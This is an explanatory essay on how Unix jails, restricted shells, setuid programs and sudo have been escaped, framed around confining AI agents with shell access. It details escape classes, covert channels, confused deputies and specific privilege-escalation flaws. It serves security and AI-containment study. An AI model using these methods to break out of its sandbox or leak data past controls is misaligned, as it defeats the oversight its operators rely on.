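# What Unix jail and restricted shell escapes predict for containing AI agents

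## What it means to confine a program on Unix

Unix is an operating system that a small group at Bell Laboratories began writing in 1969. Its descendants and imitators, mainly Linux, now run most of the world's servers. Many people shared each early Unix machine, so the system had to stop one user's programs from reading or damaging another user's files. Programmers later added stronger barriers for programs they trusted less: command interpreters that refuse certain commands, features that hide most of the file system, filters on what a program may request from the operating system, and containers, which give a group of programs its own view of the machine. People have escaped from every one of these kinds of barrier, and many of their methods are public.

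Companies now use the same barriers to confine AI agents. An agent is a language model that acts through tools. The agents discussed here have a command shell, so they can write and run programs without a person typing anything. Developers often run an agent in a sandbox, an environment meant to limit what a program can read, change or contact, and they tend to build the sandbox from existing Unix parts. The question is how much the recorded failures of those parts predict about how agents will escape, and how much changes when the confined program can reason about its confinement.

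### Users, files and the kernel

Each running program, or process, has the number of the user it runs for. Each file has the numbers of its owner and of a group of users, along with nine permission bits that set whether the owner, members of the group and everybody else can each read, write or execute the file.

The kernel is the core of the operating system. It controls the hardware and enforces permissions, and an ordinary process can reach the disk or the network only through it. To open a file, a process makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel compares the process's user number with the file's owner and permission bits, then either opens the file or returns an error. *Access Control Fundamentals*, a textbook chapter, calls the process a subject and the file an object, and the kernel authorizes the subject's operation on the object.

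This scheme is coarse because permissions belong to users, not programs. A text editor and a newly downloaded game have the same rights if the same person starts them, and either could read that person's private keys. The scheme is even coarser for root, the Unix superuser, who is exempt from most permission checks. For a long time only root could open the network port that web servers listen on, so an administrator had to start a web server with the right to erase the whole disk as well. Linux has since divided root's powers into smaller grants, but plenty of software still runs with all of them.

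Dennis Ritchie, one of Unix's two principal creators, wrote in *On the Security of UNIX*, a note dated June 1977, that the system was "not developed with security, in any realistic sense, in mind". He thought that this alone guaranteed a vast number of holes, and added that the same was true of most systems.

### From a model's text to a system call

A shell is a program that reads commands and starts other programs. A language model only produces text, so a developer has to write a program around it, often called a harness, to give it a shell. The developer also includes a format for requesting commands in the model's instructions.

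Suppose a user asks an agent why a build failed, and the model outputs a command to print the log file. The text does nothing by itself. The harness extracts the command as a string and may check it against a list of rules or ask a person to approve it. Then it starts a shell and passes it the string. The shell splits the string into words, replaces wildcards and variables with what they stand for, searches a list of directories for the named program, and has the kernel start that program as a new process. The process inherits the user ID of whoever launched the agent, by way of the harness and the shell. When it makes a system call to open the log, the kernel checks the file's permission bits and either opens the file or returns an error. The harness then adds the output to the model's next input.

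By the last step, the kernel has only a user number and a request, with no information about the task. It can't distinguish an agent reading a log from its owner reading the same log, and it has no basis for allowing the agent to read the log but not the owner's passwords. An agent that a developer launches from an ordinary account, without a sandbox, has all the developer's rights.

The command also changes on the way down. A rule in the harness applies to a command's text before the shell expands it, and a program that the shell starts can start others that never pass through the harness. Some barriers inspect the text of a command, some restrict the shell, and others filter system calls as they enter the kernel. A virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel, puts the barrier underneath the whole system. A lower barrier has fewer ways around it but less information about what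 a request is for.

### The confinement problem

The classic statement of the difficulty is Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), which imagines a customer giving private data to a service, a program that someone else wrote. If the service computes a wrong answer, the customer has that answer as evidence, but there will usually be no sign if it secretly passes the data to its owner. To confine a program, in Lampson's sense, is to run it so that it cannot leak data. A confined program may stop working, and it may be caught if it tries to leak data.

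His list of possible leaks begins with simple ones, such as the service writing the data into its owner's directory or into a temporary file that the owner reads before it disappears. Later items use things not normally thought of as messages. The owner receives a copy of the bill, and the amount can encode data, though a fixed bill format limits this to a few bits or tens of bits. Where a system prevents programs from reading and writing a file at the same moment, a service can signal by opening and closing a file, because another program can detect that the file is in use. A service can also vary how much it computes and uses the disk, while a second program on the same machine observes the changes in speed. That channel is noisy and may be very slow, but codes from information theory can carry a message through it as long as the effect is not zero.

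Lampson called this last kind a covert channel, one "not intended for information transfer at all", and distinguished it from legitimate channels such as the bill and from storage such as files. Later usage is broader. For example, *Multics Technical Bulletin 696*, part of the documentation for Multics, the time-sharing system that preceded Unix at Bell Laboratories, describes a storage covert channel in which one process fills a system-wide table and another checks whether it is full.

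Lampson assumes that a confined program keeps no memory from one call to the next. Total isolation, under which the program calls no other program, would then prevent leaks, but it rules out even requests to the operating system and is useless in practice. His workable version lets a confined program call others if each is either trusted or also confined. The customer must also determine everything the program puts into legitimate and covert channels, and the operating system must enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down. If enforcement would take too many resources, the customer can instead accept a limit on how many bits leak.

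Agents fit Lampson's rules badly. They are useful because they call other programs, and many keep notes between sessions. Their main legitimate channel is the answer or code they deliver, which the customer cannot specify in advance. At most, the operator of a working agent can expect Lampson's scheme to limit how much leaks and where it goes.

A second gap proved larger for Unix. Lampson was concerned only with leaks. He set aside keeping an untrusted program away from data it had no permission to access, because he thought people already knew how to do that well enough. He was describing what designers knew how to build, which was more than the systems people could buy provided.

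### The reference monitor

A panel working for the United States Air Force had examined those systems a year earlier. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and Anderson (1972) reported in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* that no commercial system could support this safely. The designers had planned for accidents but not for what the panel called a malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to take over the operating system from within.

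An agent with a shell is in the same position. It has permission to be on the machine, and it can write and run any code. Controls designed to contain mistakes are weak against any program that keeps trying alternatives after a refusal, whether or not it has anything like malice.

The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the user may do. One can picture the list as a table with subjects down the side, objects across the top, and the permitted operations in the cells. The panel set three requirements:

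- The mechanism must be tamper-proof, because a program that can alter the check can pass it.
- It must always be invoked. Any software that runs with the check suspended becomes part of the security mechanism, and has to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for people to analyze and test it completely. Otherwise nobody has grounds for believing that it meets the other two.

Anderson's report applies these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time. The hardware had a register that kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But for input and output, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the register's check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Counting the operating system as the monitor would make the monitor 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, too many to verify. As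 evidence that the system could be tampered with, the panel cited only that several teams had already broken in.

The Linux kernel comes reasonably close to being always invoked, but it is far from small. It has tens of millions of lines of source code, and although any one machine runs only a fraction of them, every process that shares the kernel depends on that fraction being correct. The panel also held that security added to an existing system would not withstand a malicious user, and most Unix confinement tools were added in this way.

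Anderson's panel outlined two designs. One was a new shared operating system built around a small, verified security kernel. In the other, the security kernel would divide the hardware into virtual machines, and each user would run a separate operating system on top of it. People face a similar choice today between a container, which shares its host's kernel, and a virtual machine, which does not.

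Testing could not settle the matter. Every team of authorized attackers the panel knew of had broken into its target, but a failure would have proved little, because the team might simply have lacked skill.

### Principles for protection mechanisms

The most influential advice on building such mechanisms comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. They called security a negative requirement because a designer can test that permitted actions work, but must anticipate every threat to show that forbidden ones never happen. Nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, so the paper offered eight principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious. Four of them apply to almost every Unix escape.

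Least privilege means that each program and user should have only the rights the job requires. It limits the damage from a mistake rather than preventing the mistake, and it shortens the list of programs to examine afterwards. The web server broke this principle because it had to start as root.

Fail-safe defaults deny any access that has not been explicitly permitted, including access that nobody considered. The argument for them is that they make mistakes easier to notice. If a designer leaves something off an allowlist (a list of what is permitted), a legitimate user soon complains, whereas an omission from a denylist (a list of what is forbidden) breaks nothing and goes unnoticed until an attacker finds it.

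Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, including during startup, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. Programs that approve a file and open it a moment later have the same weakness, known as a race between check and use.

Economy of mechanism is the principle that designs should be small and simple. Ordinary use does not exercise improper access paths, so people have to find them by reading the code line by line, and they can read only a limited amount of code that way.

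Another of the eight principles, least common mechanism, is to minimize machinery that all users share and depend on. The kernel beneath a set of containers fits that description. Saltzer and Schroeder called the principles warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that violates one needs a second look.

They had less confidence in the work factor, an idea borrowed from physical security that compares the effort needed to defeat a mechanism with the attacker's resources. This effort is easy to calculate for passwords. Four letters allow 26⁴ = 456,976 combinations, which is enough to stop someone typing guesses at a terminal but not a computer that tries a million a second. The effort can't be calculated for most protection mechanisms, because attackers look for an error in the implementation, and nobody can say how long it will take to find one. In practice, many Unix barriers have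 relied on that search being long and tedious for a human.

### Escape classes

An escape class is a group of escapes that share one cause. Grouping escapes this way is more useful for predicting the next one than listing every known escape. The idea comes from research on software flaws. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* collects documented failures so that designers can know more precisely what has gone wrong before. Bishop (1995), in *A Taxonomy of UNIX System and Network Vulnerabilities*, classified Unix flaws along several axes and then tested whether the scheme held for other systems.

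An escape class has a cause, a consequence and a remedy. For example, when one program starts another by name, Unix searches for it in a list of directories that the user can change. A privileged program that relies on this list may start a substitute that the user has supplied. The cause is reliance on a setting that a less privileged party controls. The consequence is that the substitute runs with the privileged program's rights, which is one form of what security researchers call a confused deputy. The remedy is for the privileged program to use its own fixed list. This search path flaw was known by 1981, and the same cause reappeared in 1993 in dynamic loading, where a program loads shared code from a list of directories as it starts.

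Buffer overflows have an even longer history. A program copies input into a fixed-size area of memory without checking the length, and the excess overwrites adjacent memory, sometimes including data that control what the program does next. The remedy is to check the length or use a language that does so automatically. The only known copy of the fourth version of Unix, from 1973, is on a tape that surfaced in late 2025. *Buffer overflow in /bin/su from UNIX v4* (Coopersmith, 2026) relays a report that its source code contains such a flaw in `su`, the program that lets one user take on the identity of another, including root. A variant affected the Unix login program in about 1978. The Internet worm of 1988 spread partly through an overflow in a network service, and overflows were still appearing in 1993.

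Matt Bishop's *Security Problems with the UNIX Operating System*, written between 1981 and 1983 and never published, describes several ways to violate the system's protections and suggests some repairs. In 2009 he used that report as the starting point for *Reflections on UNIX Vulnerabilities*, which reviews how the nature of the flaws "has (and has not)" changed since. Much of the change was in how Unix was used. It was developed among friendly colleagues but later ran businesses and public infrastructure, and it gained many more functions for an attacker to try. Search paths and buffer overflows still caused flaws after the programs in which people first found them were gone.

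Not every kind of security flaw persists. Alan Coopersmith, an engineer on Oracle's version of Unix, compared the warnings in an old Unix security report with what followed. Coopersmith (2025) observed that the report's prediction that Unix was very unlikely ever to be immune to one kind of loophole has not aged well. The report's warnings about shell injection are still relevant. Shell injection occurs when a program builds a command from text that someone else supplied and passes it to a shell, which treats part of the text as further commands. The usual remedy is to start the intended program directly, without a shell. An agent's harness cannot adopt that remedy without giving up the shell, because its purpose is to run commands that arrive as text.

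## Restricted shells

An administrator who cannot do without the shell can try to weaken it. System III, an AT&T version of Unix, came with a weakened shell called `rsh`. Its manual page, *rsh(1)* (1980), which Typewritten Software hosts, describes a shell identical to the standard one except that the user may not:

- change directory
- set PATH, the list of directories in which the shell searches for programs
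- give a command name that contains a slash
- redirect a command's output into a file

These rules depend on each other. When a command name has no slash, the shell looks for it in the listed directories, and the user can't change the list. An administrator can therefore put a few safe commands in one directory, list only that directory, and expect nothing else to start. The ban on redirection keeps the user from using the shell to create files, including new programs. But `rsh` was the standard shell under a second name, with some features switched off. The kernel was unchanged, so programs started from `rsh` kept all of the user's rights.

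Bash, the usual shell on Linux, has a similar mode called `rbash`. GNU's *The Restricted Shell*, in the current manual, lists fifteen prohibitions, including broader versions of the four old ones. The rule about PATH now protects five variables, and the rule about redirection covers six operators where System III had two. Most of the other eleven block other ways of doing what the four old rules forbid. They restrict built-in shell commands that can load a file, search another list of directories or replace the shell with another program, and they stop the shell from inheriting certain settings as it starts.

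The fifteen rules left gaps. One rule limits a built-in command that records where a program is located. But in Bash versions before 4.4-beta2, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2019-9924*, the user could change the same record through a variable called BASH_CMDS and then run any command. Red Hat rated the flaw only moderate because a restricted shell "shall not be used as a security feature alone".

### What administrators believed

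In June 1983, Bill Stewart of Bell Laboratories posted *Does 4.1BSD have a restricted shell?* on Usenet, a discussion network for Unix sites. He wanted one for a typical purpose, to provide "a fairly crippled login with a widely known password" on Berkeley's version of Unix. Joe Kalash (1983), at Berkeley, replied that the restricted shell there was almost useless because users could change PATH. Guy Harris (1983) looked through the related Version 7 shell and found that it also let users change PATH. He believed the designers expected administrators to lock PATH themselves in a startup file.

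Teachers had a similar need. *Secure Shell* (Clark, 1983) describes an older shell Clark had modified for practical exams so that it checked path names before making a system call. His students had no programming tools, and he thought they could have made their own programs only by typing in machine code, which he considered far-fetched.

In July 1984, a user named Zimmermann asked in *Is the restricted shell really secure?* whether the shell could contain Unix experts who logged in over the network, or could only control beginners. Paul McFerrin (1984) of AT&T answered that it could be secure if the administrator followed certain guidelines, such as giving users no access to the directory of approved commands. Henry Spencer (1984) replied with a remark he had heard attributed to Dennis Ritchie, roughly that nobody can build a secure restricted shell by taking things out of the regular one,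 and that Ritchie had broken every such shell he had seen.

Another story, told by Truscott (1983) in *a thought about UNIX login security*, is about Ken Thompson, the other principal creator of Unix, and Bob Morris, a security researcher at Bell Laboratories. Someone challenged them to break into a system whose restricted shell would not run any program, not even the one that prints the date. They used the shell's own language to make it read the password file as if each line were a command. The shell rejected every line, but its error messages displayed the rejected text. One account in the file had no password, so they logged in as that user, got a normal shell, and were root twenty minutes later. Schwartz (1989), in *Restricted shell isn't!*, instead named Brian Kernighan and a colleague and gave the time as under an hour, so this is an anecdote rather than a record. In both versions,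 the rules covered running programs and writing files, but nobody had thought of error messages as a way to read a file.

In an October 1984 paper on Unix security, Morris and F. T. Grampp wrote that restricted shells were useful for reducing accidents among data-entry clerks. They thought it rash to use them to contain an intruder, since most were "about as restrictive as childproof bottle caps". The paper was reprinted in AT&T Bell Laboratories' *UNIX System Readings and Applications Volume II* (1987).

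### Approved programs that start other programs

Many editors and mail programs have a shell escape, a feature that lets the user run another command without leaving the program. The restricted shell checks the editor's name when the user starts it, but does not check what the editor starts later. These escapes work because approving a program by name approves everything it can do. The user can then run any program open to the account, but only with that account's rights.

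Steven Kramer (1983) warned about this in the first Usenet thread. He was most worried about programs whose shell escape always starts one particular shell. If a program instead starts the user's login shell, the user is back in the restricted shell. Programs could find out which shell to start from a variable called SHELL. Harris explained that when SHELL named the restricted shell, System III's editor went further and refused to run commands or to open any file with a slash in its name.

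This solution worked only if every approved program used SHELL. In 1987, Stewart pointed out in *"special" shells a security hole?* that a standard library routine for running commands, used by the mail program and many others, ignored SHELL in several versions of Unix. System V Release 3 closed this gap by keeping shells started this way restricted. Nerenberg acknowledged the fix in *Restricted shell* (1989) but still thought restricted shells were easy to break, because standard Unix tools have so many uses. For example, someone who reads Usenet news needs an editor to write a reply, and few editors would check the shell's restrictions before saving a file to a forbidden place. If the user can save a working program this way, another tool may run it without a shell.

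Adding another restriction to the shell cannot stop any of this, because the shell is no longer the program making the requests. The remedy is to approve only programs that cannot start other programs or write where they shouldn't. Nerenberg suggested writing a single application with only the functions needed for the job.

### Names and the objects behind them

A restricted shell checks text, but the kernel acts on the file or directory that the text refers to. The same file or directory can have many names, so a user can reach one that a rule was supposed to protect by using a name the check doesn't recognize.

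McFerrin's guidelines depended on such checks. He put a small script in front of each approved command to reject arguments that seemed to lead outside the permitted directory. Kramer, in a message to the same thread (1984), noted that most Unix kernels treat several slashes in a row as one, so a program that inspects path names must do the same or its checks will be wrong. Clark avoided a related weakness in his exam shell by leaving out the command that creates links, because a link can give an existing file a second name that looks harmless.

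Forbidding an operation by removing its command has the same problem. David Dalva (1984) considered removing the command for changing directory, but noted that a user's own program could make the underlying system call and then start a new process in the new directory.

Grampp and Morris explained why judging whole commands is harder still by comparing two programs that let one Unix machine make requests of another. When the request is to copy a file, the receiving machine only has to check whether access to that file is legitimate. When the request is to run a command, it has to predict what the shell will do with the text, and the shell's quoting rules are designed to hide parts of a string until the shell expands it. Grampp and Morris expected an intruder with enough shell programming experience to succeed.

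Each new pattern on a denylist blocks one way to write a forbidden command but leaves the others available. The reliable fix is to restrict access to the files themselves, either with file permissions or by using chroot to hide the rest of the file system, so that the restriction holds however the command is written.

### Startup files

System III's `rsh` read a file called `.profile` from the user's home directory before enforcing its four rules. This order was deliberate, because the administrator needed to set PATH and move the user to a suitable directory without restrictions. The shell logged out anyone who tried to interrupt this setup. According to the manual, the writer of `.profile` therefore has complete control over the user's actions.

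If the user can change the startup file, the user has control instead of the administrator. Files in a home directory normally belong to the person who logs in, so an administrator who overlooks this leaves the user unconfined. Saltzer and Schroeder had asked for checks during startup for this reason. Adding more prohibitions doesn't help, because the file runs before any of them applies.

A restricted shell can also be undermined before it starts. Martin (2002), in *vulnerabilities in scponly*, examined a shell that was supposed to allow only file copying over SSH, the standard encrypted protocol for remote login. Before starting the shell, the SSH server could read settings, including a new PATH, from a file in the user's home directory. A user with permission to upload files could upload their own settings file, and scponly would then run the user's substitute for the copying program.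 Write-protecting the settings directory was not enough, because a user who controls the home directory can rename the directories in it. Martin's workaround was to make the home directory unwritable and provide a separate place for uploads. He also recommended that the shell use fixed locations for its programs, but noted that no change to the shell could undo what the SSH server had already done.

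### Scripts

When a user of `rsh` ran a script, a file of shell commands, the standard shell executed it without restrictions. This was also by design, so that an administrator could offer users a limited menu of scripts that used the full power of Unix. According to the manual, the scheme assumed that the user did not have write and execute permission in the same directory. A user who did could write a script and run it in an unrestricted shell.

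Freeman had spent about a year on a restricted shell for first-year students at the University of Toronto when he wrote *Restricted shells (or how to keep awake at night)* (1984). He described the early versions as "roughly equivalent to posting the superuser password on every wall in the city". Students kept finding holes, which the staff then plugged. Later, the university let students run programs from their own directories, which seemed fairly safe because their programming language could not make system calls. The staff also made sure that students could not write to executable files. But the copy command preserved permission bits, and students found that they could create a script that would run by copying a file already marked as executable.

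The staff modified the copy command, but any other approved program that can create or alter a file might need a similar change. Forbidding scripts altogether would have prevented this class of escapes, but it would also have disabled the administrator's menu.

The restricted shell had become stable, and Freeman reported no security problems for more than eighteen months. He still recommended the ordinary shell with good passwords over "the illusion of a restricted shell". In December 1988, Paul De Bra of AT&T wrote that the restricted shell was dying away because it was so easy to bypass.

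Restricted mode survived in bash, where scripts still run without restrictions. GNU describes the mode as "only one component of a useful restricted environment". It advises administrators to allow only a few verified commands, watch for shell escapes, place the user in a directory other than home that the user can't write to, and clear variables that change how programs behave. It also advises against letting the restricted shell run scripts, although scripts were the recommended way to build the menu in System III. For a more secure environment, GNU suggests jails, zones and containers, which the kernel enforces.

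### Shells that allow only a few programs

Ritchie objected to shells made by removing features. By 2002, Derek Martin had written rssh, which used an allowlist instead. It let users who connected over SSH run only a handful of preset file-transfer programs.

Both rssh and scponly limited users to an allowlist of programs, but most of those programs had options for starting other programs, as Jason Wies reported in December 2004. His report is preserved in Martin (2005), which announced a corrected version of rssh. The flaw was worse than an ordinary shell escape because both shells were meant to let people upload files, and an uploaded file could be the program to start. Wies proposed that administrators who needed high security store complete command lines on the server and let users choose among them.

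Martin's correction filtered out dangerous options, so rssh now had a denylist inside its allowlist. ESnet's *Command Execution Vulnerability in rssh with allowscp* (2019) disclosed an option the denylist had missed, which let users make the approved copying program load a library of their own code. Users could also select the library in an uploaded configuration file, where a filter on the command line would not catch it. Two days after ESnet reported the flaw, Martin replied that he no longer maintained rssh.

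Russ Allbery (2019), who maintained rssh for the Linux distribution Debian, responded that "a blacklist isn't at all sufficient" for programs with so many features. He replaced the filter for the copying program with an allowlist of options. According to his changelog, preserved in SourceForge's *rssh-discuss Mailing List for rssh*, the stricter check stopped people from copying several files at once, and after he relaxed it, it still rejected options that a common SSH library sends. Meanwhile, Nick Cleaton found two more ways to run commands through rsync, another approved program. In one, a configuration file could change what the command-line options meant. Debian removed rssh from its development version on 5 March 2019, according to its *News for package rssh*, and Gentoo's *rssh* (2020) told users of that distribution to uninstall it.

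Martin (2019) called rssh "insecurable, and unmaintained". The operating system and the approved programs kept gaining features, users kept asking him to approve more programs, and he regretted approving some of them. He thought a robust solution would have to come from the developers of the SSH tools. Allbery had found rssh useful for years as an extra layer around accounts he partly trusted, mostly for backups. He considered a replacement of his own that would always run one fixed command, whatever the user sent, which is close to what Wies had proposed in 2004.

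The restricted shell in Git, the version control system, had a better outcome. It is called git-shell, and it accepts three built-in commands for exchanging code, plus any that the administrator adds, and starts them without passing their text to a general shell. Insinuator's *git shell bypass by abusing less* (2017) describes a flaw that Timo Schmid found in it. An approved command could display its own help page, which opened in a pager (a program for reading text one screen at a time), and the pager could open other files and run commands. In the recommended setup, the pager's commands went back through git-shell, which refused them, so an attacker could read files and save the displayed text but not run arbitrary programs. In a less common setup, where the account's login shell was an ordinary one, the attacker could run anything the account could.

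The flaw dated back to version 1.6.1, as Jonathan Nieder noted in a reply to the fix's announcement, *Git v2.12.3 and others* (Hamano, 2017). Git's developers released corrected versions fifteen days after Schmid's report. Unlike Martin, they had the advantage of maintaining both the shell and the built-in commands it allowed.

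## Setuid programs and sudo

Escaping from a restricted shell gives a user only the account's own rights. A setuid program runs with more rights than the person who starts it, so a flaw in one can give an ordinary user root access.

Changing a password shows why Unix needs setuid programs. The system keeps everyone's password, in scrambled form, in a file that only root can write to. Users need to change their own entries, but Unix permissions cover whole files, so a user who could write to this file could also replace root's password. Users instead run `passwd`, a program owned by root that changes only the entry of whoever runs it. An extra permission bit on the program's file, the setuid bit, makes the kernel run it with its owner's rights. Dennis Ritchie invented the bit, and Bell Laboratories applied for a patent on it in 1973, according to *Setuid Demystified* (Chen, Wagner and Dean,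 2002).

A setuid process has a real user ID, which belongs to the person who started it, and an effective user ID, which belongs to the program's owner and determines what the process may do. `passwd` uses the real ID to find out whose entry it may change.

Sudo is a setuid program that lets people run commands as another user, usually root, if an administrator's configuration file permits it.

Setuid programs and sudo serve an untrusted caller who also controls the conditions in which they run. The caller chooses the arguments, decides when to start the program and can often interrupt it. The new process inherits the caller's settings, open files and default permissions for new files. In *How To Write a Setuid Program*, Bishop (1987) counted setuid programs among the most difficult to write, but thought Unix had no better option. Without them, users would have to share passwords widely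 or someone would have to rewrite the kernel.

### The confused deputy

The best-known case of a caller misdirecting a privileged program comes from Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Hardy called it "a nearly true story" in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Tymshare's operating system protected files much as Unix does.

Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler collected statistics on which language features people used and stored them in a file there called STAT, so Tymshare gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. The billing records were in SYSX too, in a file called BILL, and one user gave that name for the debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because of the license, and the debugging output replaced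 the billing records.

Hardy explained why the obvious fixes wouldn't work. The compiler couldn't refuse names in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. It couldn't refuse every name in SYSX, because someone with legitimate access might want a file in that directory. A check for BILL alone would miss other sensitive files, including any that Tymshare added later. The code that wrote debugging output was correct until Tymshare granted the license, and to notice the problem, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

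The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the license, and no way to specify which one to use for a given file. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between them, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. The rules for opening files also kept growing, and took fourteen logical operators the last time Hardy wrote them down.

Hardy traced the fault to separating the name of a file from the authority to write to it. The user supplied the name BILL, while the authority came from the license. He argued for capabilities, which are references that identify an object and authorize the holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user with no right to write to BILL would have no capability for that file to give. Hardy's company had built an operating system, KeyKOS, on this principle,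 so he was not a neutral judge, but his diagnosis also fits unrelated systems.

A Unix file descriptor, the number a process uses to refer to a file it has already opened, is similar to a capability. However, programs usually open files by name, and the kernel checks the effective user ID to determine whether to allow access, so a setuid program is in the same position as Tymshare's compiler. In the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026, a package proxy that acted for agents was also in that position.

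A confused deputy can even undermine a mechanism meant to confine programs. AppArmor, a part of the Linux kernel, restricts what individual programs may do. *CrackArmor* (Abbasi, 2026) reported that unprivileged users could trick a privileged program into changing AppArmor's rules, which they had no right to change themselves. They could then remove a service's protection or, by combining several flaws, become root. The problem dated from 2017, and Abbasi counted more than 12.6 million business systems with AppArmor enabled by default. Ubuntu's *AppArmor vulnerability fixes available* identified `su` as a program that made the attack possible on machines without containers. Ubuntu hardened `su` as a mitigation and urged users to install the kernel update as well.

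### Trust in the caller's environment

Bishop warned that replacing the caller's PATH with a fixed list, the remedy for the search path flaw, isn't enough to protect a setuid program. The standard shell also read a variable that listed the characters separating words. A user who changed this variable could make the shell read one command's name as a different command followed by an argument. Programmers sometimes exposed their programs to this attack without realizing it, because library routines for running commands start a shell internally.

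A privileged program can also expose files it leaves open. If it opens a secret file and then starts a program of the user's choice without closing the file, the second program can read it. Privileges pass to the second program in the same way. One site had made its games setuid root, and some of the games let players start a shell, which then ran as root. The site fixed this the day it was discovered.

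In each case the program relies on something its caller controls, and the caller gains the owner's rights or access to the owner's files. The remedy is for the program to reset everything it inherits to known values, and the system does some of this automatically. The system also lets only privileged processes use chroot, the system call that makes one directory appear to be the top of the file system. The Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag* explains that without this restriction, a user could make a setuid program read a false password file.

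Sudo gave users a way around that rule. It has an option for running a command inside a directory of the user's choice, if the configuration file allows it. From version 1.9.14, sudo switched to that directory while it was still checking whether the user had permission, and it could then load code the user had placed there. Even users not listed in the configuration file could therefore run anything as root. Stratascale (2025) traced the flaw to a change made in June 2023, two years before sudo's maintainer disclosed it on 30 June 2025 in Miller (2025), *CVE-2025-32463*. The developers reversed the change and marked the option for removal. CSA Singapore's *Active Exploitation of CVE-2025-32463 in the Sudo Command-line Utility*, a government alert, says attackers were reportedly using the flaw.

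### Races between check and use

A setuid program that runs as root often has to check whether the user who ran it may use a file. It can't check by trying to open the file, because root can open almost anything. Unix provides the `access` system call to check the user's own rights. The program passes the file's name to `access` and, if the user has permission, uses the name again to open the file. Between these two steps, the user can make the name refer to a different file, so that the program opens a file as root that the user could not have opened.

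The gap may be very short, but the user can usually rerun the program until an attack succeeds. Using this one call safely is hard enough that Dean and Hu (2004) devoted a whole paper to it, *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*.

Bishop described two related races. A program that closes a temporary file and later reopens it may open a replacement instead, which is hard to detect if both files have the same owner. A setuid program may also create a file for its caller and then transfer ownership. If the caller has set permissive default file permissions and interrupts the program before the transfer, the file still belongs to the privileged user but anyone can write to it. That mattered for `at`, which runs commands at a later time, because it treated the owner of a command file as the person who had requested the commands.

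Each race occurs because the program looks up a name twice and relies on finding the same object both times. The program can avoid this by opening the file once and checking the open file. It can also give up its extra rights before opening the file, so that the kernel checks the caller's rights as part of the same operation. Bishop also suggested splitting the job between two processes, one that gives up its privileges and creates the file, and another that sends it the data. System call filters have had races too, because a program can change a request after a filter has approved it.

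### Privileges that a program fails to drop

Giving up privileges correctly is hard. Modern Unix systems keep a saved user ID alongside the real and effective ones, so that a process can drop its privileges temporarily and restore them later. To drop them permanently, it must remove the privileged ID from all three. Chen and colleagues found that `setuid`, the most common system call for this, changed either one ID or all three, depending on the version of Unix and the process's privileges, and reported success in both cases.

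The first example is sendmail, a mail program that ran as root and tried to drop root's rights permanently before doing anything risky for a user. A bug in Linux before version 2.2.16 let a user start sendmail without one of root's usual powers. The call meant to drop root's rights then changed only the effective user ID and left root in the saved user ID. Sendmail's developers later made the sensible decision to reduce its privileges by giving it the rights of a special group instead of making it setuid root. But the call that dropped group rights worked fully only for root, so sendmail now kept those rights in the saved group ID. In both cases an attacker first had to take over sendmail through some other flaw, but the failed drop removed the protection that was supposed to limit the damage.

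Chen and colleagues also built a model of the system calls by running them automatically from different combinations of IDs. It revealed errors in manual pages and an inconsistency in the Linux kernel. They advised programmers to:

- use a newer call, `setresuid`, that sets all three IDs explicitly
- drop group rights before user rights
- check the result, including by confirming that an attempt to regain the privileges fails

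Sudo still had a flaw of this kind in 2026. When sudo sends an email notification, it tries to drop privileges before starting the mail program. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-35535* (2026), sudo did not stop if that step failed. Abbasi showed how a user could exploit the AppArmor flaw to make that step fail, so that sudo sent the mail as root. Sudo-rs, a rewrite of sudo, was unaffected because its developers had decided that it would not send email.

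### Memory errors

A buffer overflow in a setuid root program gives an attacker root, whereas one in an ordinary program gives only the rights of whoever is running it. The best-known overflow in sudo involved escape characters, which sudo adds to some arguments so that a shell will treat them as plain text. Sudo later removes the escape characters to compare the command with its configuration file. The tests for adding and removing them differed slightly, so in one case sudo removed characters it had never added and copied data past the end of a buffer.

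Qualys' *CVE-2021-3156* (2021) reported that any local user could become root this way on a machine with sudo's default configuration. The flaw had been in the code since July 2011 when Qualys disclosed it on 26 January 2021. The fix made the two tests consistent and corrected the copying. Edge (2021), in *A major vulnerability in Sudo*, thought that reading the code or testing it with random input could have found the flaw earlier, and saw it as a sign of complacency that nobody had. Edge also cautioned that a rewrite in a safer programming language would be new code that needed scrutiny.

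### Bishop's rules

Bishop's 1987 paper ends with eleven rules for setuid programs, several of which follow from the failures above. A setuid program should use the least powerful identity that will do. The games, for instance, could have belonged to a user who owned nothing else. The program should also reset its user IDs before starting another program and close any files that the next program doesn't need. Another rule is never to make shell scripts setuid, because a shell is too powerful and complicated to control.

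A setuid program should stop if it meets an error it can't safely handle, contrary to the usual advice to make programs robust. When early versions of `su` couldn't read the password file, they treated this as a sign of disaster and gave the user root privileges to repair it.

The later record suggests that the rules were sound but publishing them was not enough. In 2002, Chen and colleagues quoted an observation that most people who wrote setuid programs still didn't understand how to do it well. Sudo's mail flaw broke the rule about stopping on errors 39 years after Bishop wrote it. Such rules depend on programmers getting every privileged line right, so another approach is to have fewer of those lines.

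### Privilege separation

OpenSSH, the most common SSH server, needs root privileges to check passwords and start sessions as different users. It also has to process data from strangers before they log in. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split it into two processes. A child process handles the network data. It runs under an otherwise unused user ID and uses chroot to confine itself to an empty directory. A small privileged process, the monitor, performs a few specific operations on request. For example, the child can request a signature made with the server's secret key but can't request the key itself.

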